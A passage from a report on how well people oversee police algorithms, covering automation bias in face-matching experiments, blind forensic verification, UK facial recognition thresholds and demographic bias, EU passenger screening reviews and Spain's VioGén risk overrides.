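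Volunteers without labels wrongly accepted 19% of non-matching pairs. With labels, volunteers accepted 25% of non-matching pairs marked "same" and 17% of those marked "different". Labels from a computer and labels from a human had almost the same effect, although 18% of volunteers asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

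The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before they answered "same". Howard and colleagues found no clear sign that the volunteers became worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, as they should have if the labels had distracted them from the faces. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore do little good, since they were already looking. The average shift was small, about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, so it matters most for pairs that a reviewer already finds doubtful.

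Other experiments have found the same effect. In an earlier one by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed labels that were wrong a fifth of the time, even after being told to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied on the algorithm more when masks made the faces harder to compare. If blurred footage also increases this reliance, officers will depend most on the software for the images on which it is least reliable.

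A newer experiment used a more realistic system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people in the United States saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65% to 79%, and the gain was larger for pairs they had seen for two seconds than for those they had seen for ten. But anyone who copied the system every time would have scored 92%. Participants kept many of their own wrong answers and gave up some right ones. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell once they saw its answer, by about 31% in relative terms after a ten-second view and about 45% after a shorter one. The difference between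 those two drops was not statistically significant, and six pairs are too few to show that haste made the drop larger.

The table shows how often people switched to the system's answer, according to how sure they had been of their own.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
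| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

The rates are nearly identical, so people showed little sign of being able to tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. The rates are shares of all answers at that level of confidence, including those that already agreed with the system, so people gave way more often than this when they disagreed with it. The similarity is probably due partly to the design of the experiment. The faces had disappeared by the time people gave their second answer, so they could only choose between trusting their own judgment and trusting the system's answer. An officer who can keep both pictures on the screen has a better chance of spotting the system's mistakes.

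Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of oversight when the system is this good. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a person who copied every answer would score higher than nearly everyone else but never catch an error. *Trust in automation* reported that people who trusted automation more gained more from its help, as one would expect if copying is the best strategy. The relevant measure for an override rule is how reviewers perform on the system's mistakes, but an experiment with a realistic system contains few of them.

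Stewart and Kukucka (2025) simulated a police database search more closely in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They asked 149 US adults to compare a surveillance camera image of a robber with three possible matches, none of whom was the robber. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People thought the candidate with 98 looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to name him as the culprit. In the other task, each candidate had randomly assigned biographical details. Of the 84 people who named a culprit, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

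This suggests that a criminal record can mislead a reviewer more than a score, though race confounds the comparison because the scores appeared with white faces and the biographies with black ones. Most participants also failed an attention check. If the result holds for investigators, it is a problem for searches of custody photographs, where the candidates already have a police history and reviewers may favour the one whose past seems to fit the crime.

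### Passport officers, examiners and super-recognisers

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student who came to the desk with a photograph on a laptop. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, even though the researchers had only a small group of students from which to pick lookalikes. In a second test, officers did about as well as students at comparing photographs. Years of service made no difference in either test, perhaps because passport officers rarely learn whether a decision was right.

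Unlike those tests, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) included an algorithm. The software searched a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. The reviewer had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched.

| Group | Number tested | Correct |
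|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who review these lists daily | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

This passport office sends suspected fraud to the examiners, so of these face-matching tests, the study comes closest to testing expert escalation. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, but they overlooked the right person as often as everyone else did and were still wrong on nearly a third of the lists. Sending a doubtful match to an examiner should therefore prevent some wrongful stops, but it probably won't recover many missed suspects. The study included only seven examiners. They saw fresh lists instead of cases that a colleague had referred, so the experiment measured their skill but not the effect of escalation itself.

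It is not clear why they were better. They may have learned from each other and from feedback, or people who were good at the job may have stayed in it. Ability varies widely and has little to do with seniority. Individual passport staff in the 2015 study scored from 20% to 85%. A force that escalates by rank could easily send a match from a constable who is good at matching faces to a superintendent who is worse at it.

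Some forces look for "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at matching or remembering faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, analysed 270 volunteers from the Berlin police, of whom 68 qualified as super-recognisers on laboratory tests. As a group, the 68 did better on all five parts of a separate test built from authentic police images. But the laboratory tests only weakly predicted how well an individual officer would do, so a force should test candidates on the kind of images they will review. Whether super-recognisers resist a wrong answer from an algorithm is largely untested.

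### What a second reviewer adds

Howard and colleagues describe earlier work by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people discussed faces and did better than individuals. But a pair's performance was limited by that of its stronger member, so a police force might do as well by finding that person and letting them decide.

Fingerprint research offers better evidence on checking. In blind verification, a second examiner compares the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimated the effect of this check from different examiners' decisions on the same prints. The examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the true matches. A second, independent examiner would have disagreed with 81% of those errors and repeated the rest. If a later review settled every disagreement correctly, this error rate would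 drop to about 1.7%.

That is a large improvement, but 19% is about twice what one would expect if the examiners' errors were unrelated. Much of the benefit may come from a second look, even by the same examiner. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they avoided 70% of their own earlier errors. All these figures concern missed matches. A wrongful arrest usually begins with a false match, and second examiners could catch those at a quite different rate.

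A second review is less useful when the reviewer knows the first answer. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* studied real casework in which a second firearms examiner reviewed the first one's conclusion about how strongly the evidence linked two items. Blind reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of the conclusions, while reviewers who knew the conclusion disagreed with 12.5%. Knowing the conclusion therefore meant about 30 fewer disagreements per 100 cases, and fewer chances for someone to re-examine the evidence. The true answers were unknown, so the study can't show how many of those 30 disagreements would have exposed a mistake.

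Knowing the answer would have this effect for several reasons. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a label from a human lowered the resemblance people required for a match as much as a label from a computer did, and a colleague's signature on a form is much like such a label. A proposed match also changes the task, because the checker tends to look for similarities that support it, and two similar faces or bullets will always have some. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, point out that a US ballistics database tells examiners that its leads "must be confirmed", wording that encourages them to agree.

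Disagreeing with a colleague is also unpleasant. *Bias in open peer-review* found that English appeal judges were 30 percentage points more likely to uphold a ruling when they were about to work with the judge who had made it.

Scurich and Albright report that in the firearms study, reviewers who knew the first examiner's conclusion were less likely to disagree with it, especially when that examiner had the higher status. This is a reason to send cases up the hierarchy, since a senior reviewer has less reason to defer to a junior colleague than the reverse. But when examiners proposed different conclusions, the senior examiner's was also more likely to become the final answer, with odds about 2.5 times as high. That is useful only if senior examiners are more often right, which the study could not test.

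Scurich and Albright also analyse a 2023 proficiency test in which firearms examiners wrongly declared a match in about 19% of the difficult comparisons. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to check the conclusion. The colleague knew what the examiner had concluded and agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright argue that such a check is worse than none, because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They want laboratories to abandon the practice, but accept that blind verification needs more research too.

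If a force passes on only the matches that the first officer approved, the second officer can infer the first officer's answer without being told, so the check isn't blind. To keep it blind, the force would have to mix in some pairs that the first officer rejected, or some known to be false.

The closest experiments studied pairs of volunteers, specialist examiners and laboratory colleagues. None tested a police review board, or a superintendent reviewing a constable's face match. A board's job also differs because it judges whole tools. Researchers could test boards by giving several panels the same proposal with a hidden flaw, such as an accuracy trial that used only well-lit photographs, and seeing which panels noticed it.

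### Green's case against human oversight policies

Findings like these led Green (2022) to argue, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that governments have built their rules on an untested assumption that reviewers can do what the rules expect. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others go further, such as a Washington State law that allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Few of the policies cite evidence for the assumption, and those that mention evidence usually do so to express doubts.

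He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. A legislature that would hesitate to approve an error-prone algorithm may approve it once a human has the final decision. The agency and the supplier then benefit, but the algorithm's faults remain, and the official who accepted its output is blamed when something goes wrong.

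Green would not remove the human or ban all government algorithms. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, with or without a reviewer.
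2. The agency publishes the justification, and cannot use the tool until it has passed a democratic public review.

Toronto's rule that a civilian board must approve riskier tools resembles the second stage. The first stage is more demanding than most police policies because a force would have to show that its own operators reject false matches when working with their usual screens and workload. This is reasonable, since a force could run such a test in a few days with old photographs.

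The experiments support Green's first step if it claims only that reviewers don't catch errors reliably. Reviewers do catch some errors, and in Hua and colleagues' study people with a fallible system did much better than people without one. The second step is a claim about politics, which face-matching tests can't settle. It needs evidence that agencies adopt worse tools when a rule promises human review. Green's remedy also moves the burden from one group of reviewers to another, and there is no experimental evidence that public boards are any better at spotting a bad algorithm than officers are at spotting a bad match.

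### Training, screen design and selective review

The main reply to Green is that most of these experiments test badly designed oversight. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight can work if an organisation assigns the job explicitly, trains people for it, gives them suitable tools and spreads the work over several layers. They distinguish three levels of ambition for human reviewers: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the system than either could alone. Because this is a framework rather than a trial, its credibility depends on the evidence for each part.

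The evidence that training helps is weak. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, but they did no better than students. Training that tells people whether each answer was right looks more promising, though White and colleagues call the gains modest. Selecting people who are already good at the task would probably improve accuracy more, and sooner.

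Screen design can reduce the influence of the algorithm's answer. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* found that a bare "match" label biased people towards answering "match", and that showing the similarity score instead reduced this bias. But scores also influence people, as Stewart and Kukucka found when random scores changed how alike people thought two faces were. They recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled a search system's results and fingerprint examiners still favoured whichever print was at the top.

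Recording a decision before seeing the AI's answer takes little effort, but it does not fully protect against the AI's errors. Hua and colleagues' participants all committed to an answer before they saw the system's, and many then abandoned a correct one. But because both answers are on record, a manager can see who changed their mind, in which direction, and how often the change was a mistake.

A police force could also keep the person's judgement separate from the algorithm's. Howard and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both note that studies that statistically combined independent judgements from people and algorithms found higher accuracy than either achieved alone. This is the best evidence that people can add something to a good algorithm, but the people in these studies did not oversee the algorithm.

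Selective review would build on this by escalating only the cases where the person and the system disagree, but it would need capable first reviewers. In Hua and colleagues' data, participants' first answers must have differed from the system's in at least three cases out of ten, and in most of those the participant was wrong. With reviewers like that, examiners would mostly be correcting the reviewers' errors rather than the system's. Selective review would also miss any lookalike that fooled both the reviewer and the system.

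### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Hua and colleagues created time pressure by removing the faces after a few seconds, but gave people unlimited time to answer. An officer on the street can keep looking at the pictures on the phone but has little time to decide, because the person is walking away and colleagues are waiting. A mistake in either direction also has consequences. Nobody can infer from a web experiment whether these pressures make officers more careful or more inclined to stop the person and resolve any doubt afterwards.

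Errors are also far more common in the laboratory than in real work. In most of these tests, half of the pairs or lists contained no match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite research in which people missed more false identities when those made up only a tenth of the cases. Officers seldom see false alerts, so they may catch a smaller share of them than the volunteers did.

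Other differences favour the police. Officers can see how someone moves, ask for a name and look at a driving licence, while volunteers see only two cropped photographs. Officers may also be able to call an expert examiner, but earlier studies found that examiners outperform novices most clearly when they have longer to look. An examiner with a few seconds to decide may therefore help less than the results above suggest.

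The volunteers' lack of training matters less than it may seem, because many federal staff who used facial recognition were also untrained. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

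## What operating records show about thresholds and reversals

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and put its false alert rate at 0.0003%, the BBC reported. That is ten false alerts, compared with the 962 arrests the force announced in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

The published false alert rate of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned, but a reviewer sees only the alerts. None of the arrests followed a false alert. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, of which at most about 1% were false. That share is still low, but it could be some 3,000 times the published rate.

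The table compares this with three other operations. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the scans and false alerts for fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and the Home Office gives the number of arrests. The Sussex figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and the figures for London railway stations come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

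| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | At least 972 | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | At least 174 | 1 | 173 |
| Sussex Police, to early 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | At least 2 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, February to September 2026 | Over 500,000 | At least 1 | 1 | 0 |

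Croydon and the stations had similar numbers of scans and one false alert each. In Croydon, that was less than 1% of alerts, while at the stations it was the only alert in the first 330,000 scans, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). A reversal rate of 100% on one alert is no evidence that the software or the officers were worse than in Croydon. Either few people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the cameras missed them, and the number of alerts is not enough to tell which.

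Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate, but its 61 correct alerts in a row are compatible with nearly 5% of its alerts being false in the long run. London's yearly average also doesn't show how much worse some days are. At that average, about one in ten deployments the size of Wood Green's would produce a false alert, but the Wood Green deployment produced two in one afternoon.

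More recent London totals are similar. The Metropolitan Police commissioner reports more than 2,100 arrests overall, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces "last year", in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about three arrests per 10,000 faces. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

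At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. Officers were checking whether people had broken the conditions imposed on them, and most apparently had not, so the 79 stops without an arrest were not reversals.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black. The Metropolitan Police said that this was a very small sample and that the demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%, so the imbalance is significant compared with London's population, which was 13.5% black in the 2021 census. It might not be significant if close to half the people passing the cameras were black, or if the watchlist contained a large share of black people, since false matches usually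 pair people of the same ethnicity and sex.

### How police chose the live match threshold

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use facial recognition software made by NEC. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested it with about 400 volunteers and published the results in 2023. At each threshold, the laboratory measured how often the software recognised people on the watchlist and how often it wrongly flagged people who were not.

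At a threshold of 0.6 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the people it should have and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At 0.56, it wrongly flagged black people significantly more often than white or Asian people. The laboratory recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible. The Metropolitan Police used 0.64 in Wood Green.

At a false alert rate of one in 6,000, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, and more with the force's larger watchlists, but the force recorded only ten. The stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. Cameras may also get a poorer view of people in a crowd, which would lower the scores of both correct and incorrect matches. If so, the system is also missing more suspects than the test suggested. This cannot be checked from police records, because the system deletes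 comparisons that score below the threshold.

A threshold is meaningful only for the software it was tested on. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) notes that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable, so 0.64 on the NEC system may be stricter than 0.8 on another. The laboratory therefore tested a second live system separately, using the same method and images, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

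### Following 42 alerts in the London trials

Live alerts were much less reliable when the Metropolitan Police began testing the technology. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the force's ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they followed 42 alerts from the screen to the street:

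| Stage | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators rejected the match on screen | 16 |
| Operators accepted it, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was right | 8 |

Operators reversed 38% of the software's alerts, but 14 of the 22 people whom officers then stopped were the wrong person. The reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that operators were sceptical of the software. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone. The force preferred to calculate its error rate as a share of all faces scanned, which gave about one in 1,000.

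By 2024–25, officers were rejecting fewer than 1% of alerts before a stop. They rejected four of the ten false alerts at that stage, compared with 16 of 30 in the trials, assuming all 16 rejected matches were false. These numbers are too small to show whether officers had become better or worse at spotting errors, but there is no sign that they improved. The reversal rate fell because the system produced far fewer false alerts for officers to reject.

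### The dispute over the police photo database

A higher threshold spared officers many false alerts in live use, but police chiefs who tried a higher threshold on the Police National Database abandoned it within weeks. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs from across the UK, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), and the threshold determines which of them an operator sees as possible matches.

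In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches. It reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to council documents, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14% at the higher threshold. The council accepted that the change had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but considered the loss of operational effectiveness too great.

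At the higher threshold, 42 more searches in every 100 returned nobody, but the percentages do not show how many of those 42 had previously returned the right person. If most had, the change made many crimes harder to solve, whereas police lost little and fewer innocent people came under suspicion if most had returned only lookalikes. Police could have found out by rerunning the searches for suspects in solved cases at both thresholds.

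Comparisons between forces also depend on how each counts matches. Police Scotland searched for matches to 3,813 images in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review*. The match rate was 2%, partly because of poor custody photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Some of the gap between 2% and 56% may arise because one figure counts matches that a person accepted and the other counts any search that returned a candidate.

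The laboratory's later test shows more clearly what each threshold does. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) among about 180,000 photographs. The volunteer's own photograph was included in 3,513 searches and absent from 3,914. The second column below gives the share of searches that found the right person when the photograph was included. The other columns give the share that returned at least one wrong person when it was absent.

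| Threshold | Right person found | Any false match, all volunteers | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the system produces false matches for black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This is correct at a threshold of 0.8, but the figure for white women seems to come from a single search, so the true ratio could be quite different. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to about five, but the problem gets worse because the gap between the two false match rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

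Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches but creates a different inequality. The software then finds 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of black volunteers (83% of black men). A missed match may help a guilty person, and it can leave a victim without justice or a missing person unidentified. At 0.85, the laboratory found few false matches, with no statistically significant demographic difference in them, and the software still found 97% of the volunteers. On these results alone, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise.

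The test was easier than real searches because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas an investigator may have only a blurred still. A true match from a poor image gets a lower score, so a high threshold would miss more culprits than the table shows. This may be why the council's change cut potential matches by three-quarters.

The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If each photograph carried the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20% against 19 million photographs. This assumption is crude because some faces attract many false matches and others almost none, and blurred images would also lower the scores of lookalikes. Still, police cannot copy a threshold from the laboratory without testing it on their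 own images and database.

The laboratory also left comparisons between two identical twins among the volunteers out of its false match rates. The software's scores for one twin against the other were as high as those for two photographs of the same person. Close relatives like Shaun Thompson and his brother are less alike than identical twins, but they can cause the same problem.

### Who appears in the results

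The laboratory argued that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than bias in the algorithm does. In one calculation, it gave each ethnic group and sex an equal number of searches at a threshold of 0.7. Black women then made up 37% of the false matches at the top of the list. When it weighted the searches to reflect police arrests, their share fell to 9%.

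The results are still very unequal when weighted by arrests. White men accounted for 69% of arrests in the figures the laboratory used, but only 29% of the false matches at the top of the list. Asian men accounted for 7% of arrests and 27% of those false matches. The laboratory's photograph collection contained equal numbers from each group, so the proportions in the real database will differ. Even so, police cannot assume that their usual mix of suspects cancels out the bias.

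These people have been in custody before, and many may have no connection with the crime. The laboratory did not test how many false matches the operators would reject. The Home Office relies on operators and investigators to catch false matches, and says that police have reissued the training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

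CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises findings from the police inspectorate for England and Wales. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match without enough other checks, and forces did not always record their searches. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% from 2024, though the two figures may not be measured in the same way. Neither figure includes the operators' decisions, so they can't be used to calculate a reversal rate.

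### A threshold that outsiders could not check

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office disclosed that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false match rates differ between demographic groups. At 0.8, one in ten searches for a black woman who isn't in the database returns a false match, though the Home Office described the problem as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

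The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of the problem more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) said that police had put the tool into use without adequate safeguards.

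The council changed a national threshold twice in about a month, affecting some 25,000 searches each month. This was a larger decision than any superintendent makes about a camera van. Forces that wanted more leads could press for the change, but the data protection regulator was unaware of the issue. Fussey, responding to the documents, questioned whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. An outside reviewer might have reached the same decision, but could have asked how many of the lost matches were correct.

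The council could also have used the higher threshold to trigger escalation rather than to limit what operators see. An operator would review searches with a candidate above it as usual. If the best candidate fell between the two thresholds, a specialist who did not know the operator's opinion would also have to check it. On the 2024 figures, about 10,500 searches a month would fall into that range, and checking them at ten minutes each would occupy about 12 people full time. The police would keep the weaker leads but would pay for extra checks on the matches most likely to be wrong.

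The Home Office's preferred remedy is a new algorithm that it says has no significant demographic bias. It had expected the software to be operational in 2026, but now says forces can roll it out from 2027. The new software would still need a threshold, so police would again have to trade off missed suspects against false matches.

### Passenger data in the EU

Airlines flying into and out of the EU send booking records to national passenger information units, which screen them for terrorists and serious criminals. Staff review the automated matches before the unit passes any to the police or another authority.

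In its 2020 review of the system, the European Commission reported that automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that units passed on 0.11% of all passengers after individual review. Reviewers therefore rejected about 81% of the matches.

Part of the reason is data quality. A booking record may lack a date of birth, so a passenger can match a wanted person by name alone. A reviewer with access to other records can often resolve that kind of error more confidently than someone comparing two similar faces. But the 1,100 referrals are only the people the unit thought worth passing on, and the Commission's percentages do not include how many of them the authorities later found to be involved in serious crime.

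The Court of Justice of the EU considered the system in case C-817/19, which the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains brought. In its judgment of June 2022, it noted that at least five out of six people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrong matches. The Court did not strike the system down for this. It held that the system's suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly, and set conditions for that review:

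- National rules must give reviewers clear and precise guidance, so that they treat similar cases alike.
- Reviewers must use objective criteria to check whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the match is discriminatory.
- If the review does not produce reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The unit must keep records that allow others to check whether the processing was lawful.
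- The authorities that receive a match must, where appropriate, give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the automated result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the matching criteria without human intervention. One of its concerns was that a reviewer has no good way to judge whether a match is justified if nobody can tell why the software chose the passenger.

These conditions are more specific than the UK's requirement for "meaningful human involvement", and a regulator could check a unit's guidance and records against them. But a unit could meet them all and still interrupt thousands of innocent people's journeys if its reviewers approve the wrong matches. A high rejection rate also doesn't undo the initial intrusion, because the software has already processed every passenger's booking and an official has examined the records of the 4,800 people per million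 whom the unit then clears.

### VioGén and changes in one direction

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a form about the case, and the software calculates a risk level. They fill in more forms as the case develops. Each level carries compulsory protection measures, according to *Datos estadísticos* (2026), from Spain's Interior Ministry.

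Under the rules before VioGén-2, an officer who disagreed with the software could raise the risk level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases, which means they raised it in about 5%.

An upward-only rule makes sense if giving a woman too little protection is much worse than giving her too much. But it also means that the 5% includes only upward corrections. An officer who believed that a score was far too high had to accept it, and the case then looked like agreement. If overrated cases take up a lot of officers' time, the rule could leave less protection for the women in most danger.

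Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024. The Secretary of State for Security signed the Interior Ministry's new protocol for using it, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in January 2025. The protocol took effect on 1 July and merged several earlier instructions, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). It has four risk levels: low, medium, high and extreme. The older system had a fifth level, below low, for cases in which it detected no particular risk. Without that level, even the lowest score now carries the compulsory measures for low risk, whether or not an officer intervenes.

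This will also affect the reversal rate. An officer who raised a case from the old bottom level to low was overriding the software, but the new system gives that case a low rating automatically. The reversal rate could therefore drop even if officers were as careful as before, so the 5% figure should not be applied to VioGén-2.

In 2019, Spain added a separate "special relevance" category to VioGén for cases in which a combination of warning signs pointed to a greater chance of very serious or lethal violence. Police had to alert the judge and prosecutor to these cases. This escalation threshold depends on the pattern of answers on the form, so it can apply even if the officer has no doubts. *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), from Spain's Interior Ministry, still includes the category under the new protocol.

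Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the risk assessment because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating. These deaths are a good reason to examine why nobody raised the ratings, but they do not show that the software ranks cases badly. Suppose 9,000 women rated low each have a one in 3,000 chance of being killed, and 100 women rated high each have a one in 100 chance. On average, three women in the low group and one in the high group would be killed, although each woman in the high group is in 30 times as much danger.

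### What a reversal rate depends on

EU passenger units rejected about 81% of automated matches and Spanish officers changed about 5% of risk levels, but it does not follow that the EU reviewers were more careful. Let f be the share of outputs that are false, c the share of false outputs that the reviewer rejects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reversal rate is then:

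r = f × c + (1 − f) × w

The table gives invented results for 100 outputs, with good and poor software and careful and careless reviewers.

| Software | Reviewer | False outputs | False outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Reversal rate | False outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Careful | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Good | Careless | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 8 |
| Poor | Careful | 50 | 45 | 1 | 46% | 5 |
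| Poor | Careless | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 40 |

A reversal rate of 10% can come from good software with a careful reviewer, where one false output gets through, or from poor software with a careless reviewer, where 40 do. A careful reviewer with poor software has the highest reversal rate but still lets through more errors than an equally careful reviewer with good software.

Changing the match threshold can also alter the reversal rate, even if reviewers behave the same way. When the police chiefs' council raised its threshold, the software removed many weak candidates before an operator saw them. If most of those were false, operators would have had fewer matches to reject. A manager who saw only the reversal rate could have mistaken the drop for complacency.

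An agency can separate the two explanations by mixing test cases with known answers into the normal work. These cases should include lookalikes. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the false matches and 2% of the correct ones in the test, and their overall reversal rate is 10%. Rearranging the formula gives f = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 14%. Out of every 100 matches, about 14 are false, and reviewers miss between five and six of those.

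This works for faces and names but is harder for VioGén's forecasts. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and she is not harmed again, the extra protection may have worked, or the original score may have been right.

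## Field studies that link overrides to later outcomes

Studies of what happens after someone overrules a score in a real case come mostly from courts, detention and child protection. Laboratory studies can show whether a reviewer notices a planted error, but they can't show these later outcomes.

Immigration detention is the closest of these settings to policing, because officers of an enforcement agency make the decisions and answer to supervisors. Parole supervision is also fairly close. Bail judges are independent of the police, and they see people whom officers have already arrested. Sentencing is further from policing, since judges also consider blame and punishment. Staff on a child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate a family, much as a detective decides whether to follow up a lead, but they don't arrest anyone. All the tools in these studies forecast behaviour, so the results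 apply more directly to police risk scores than to face matches.

### Selective labels

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and eight of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a rate of 10%. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 65 of those the judge released, and five of those 65 got into trouble. The judge detained the other 15. The algorithm's rate would have been about 6% (five in 80) if none of those 15 had gotten into trouble, and 25% (20 in 80) if all of them had. Nobody knows what the 15 would have done, so the records cannot show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

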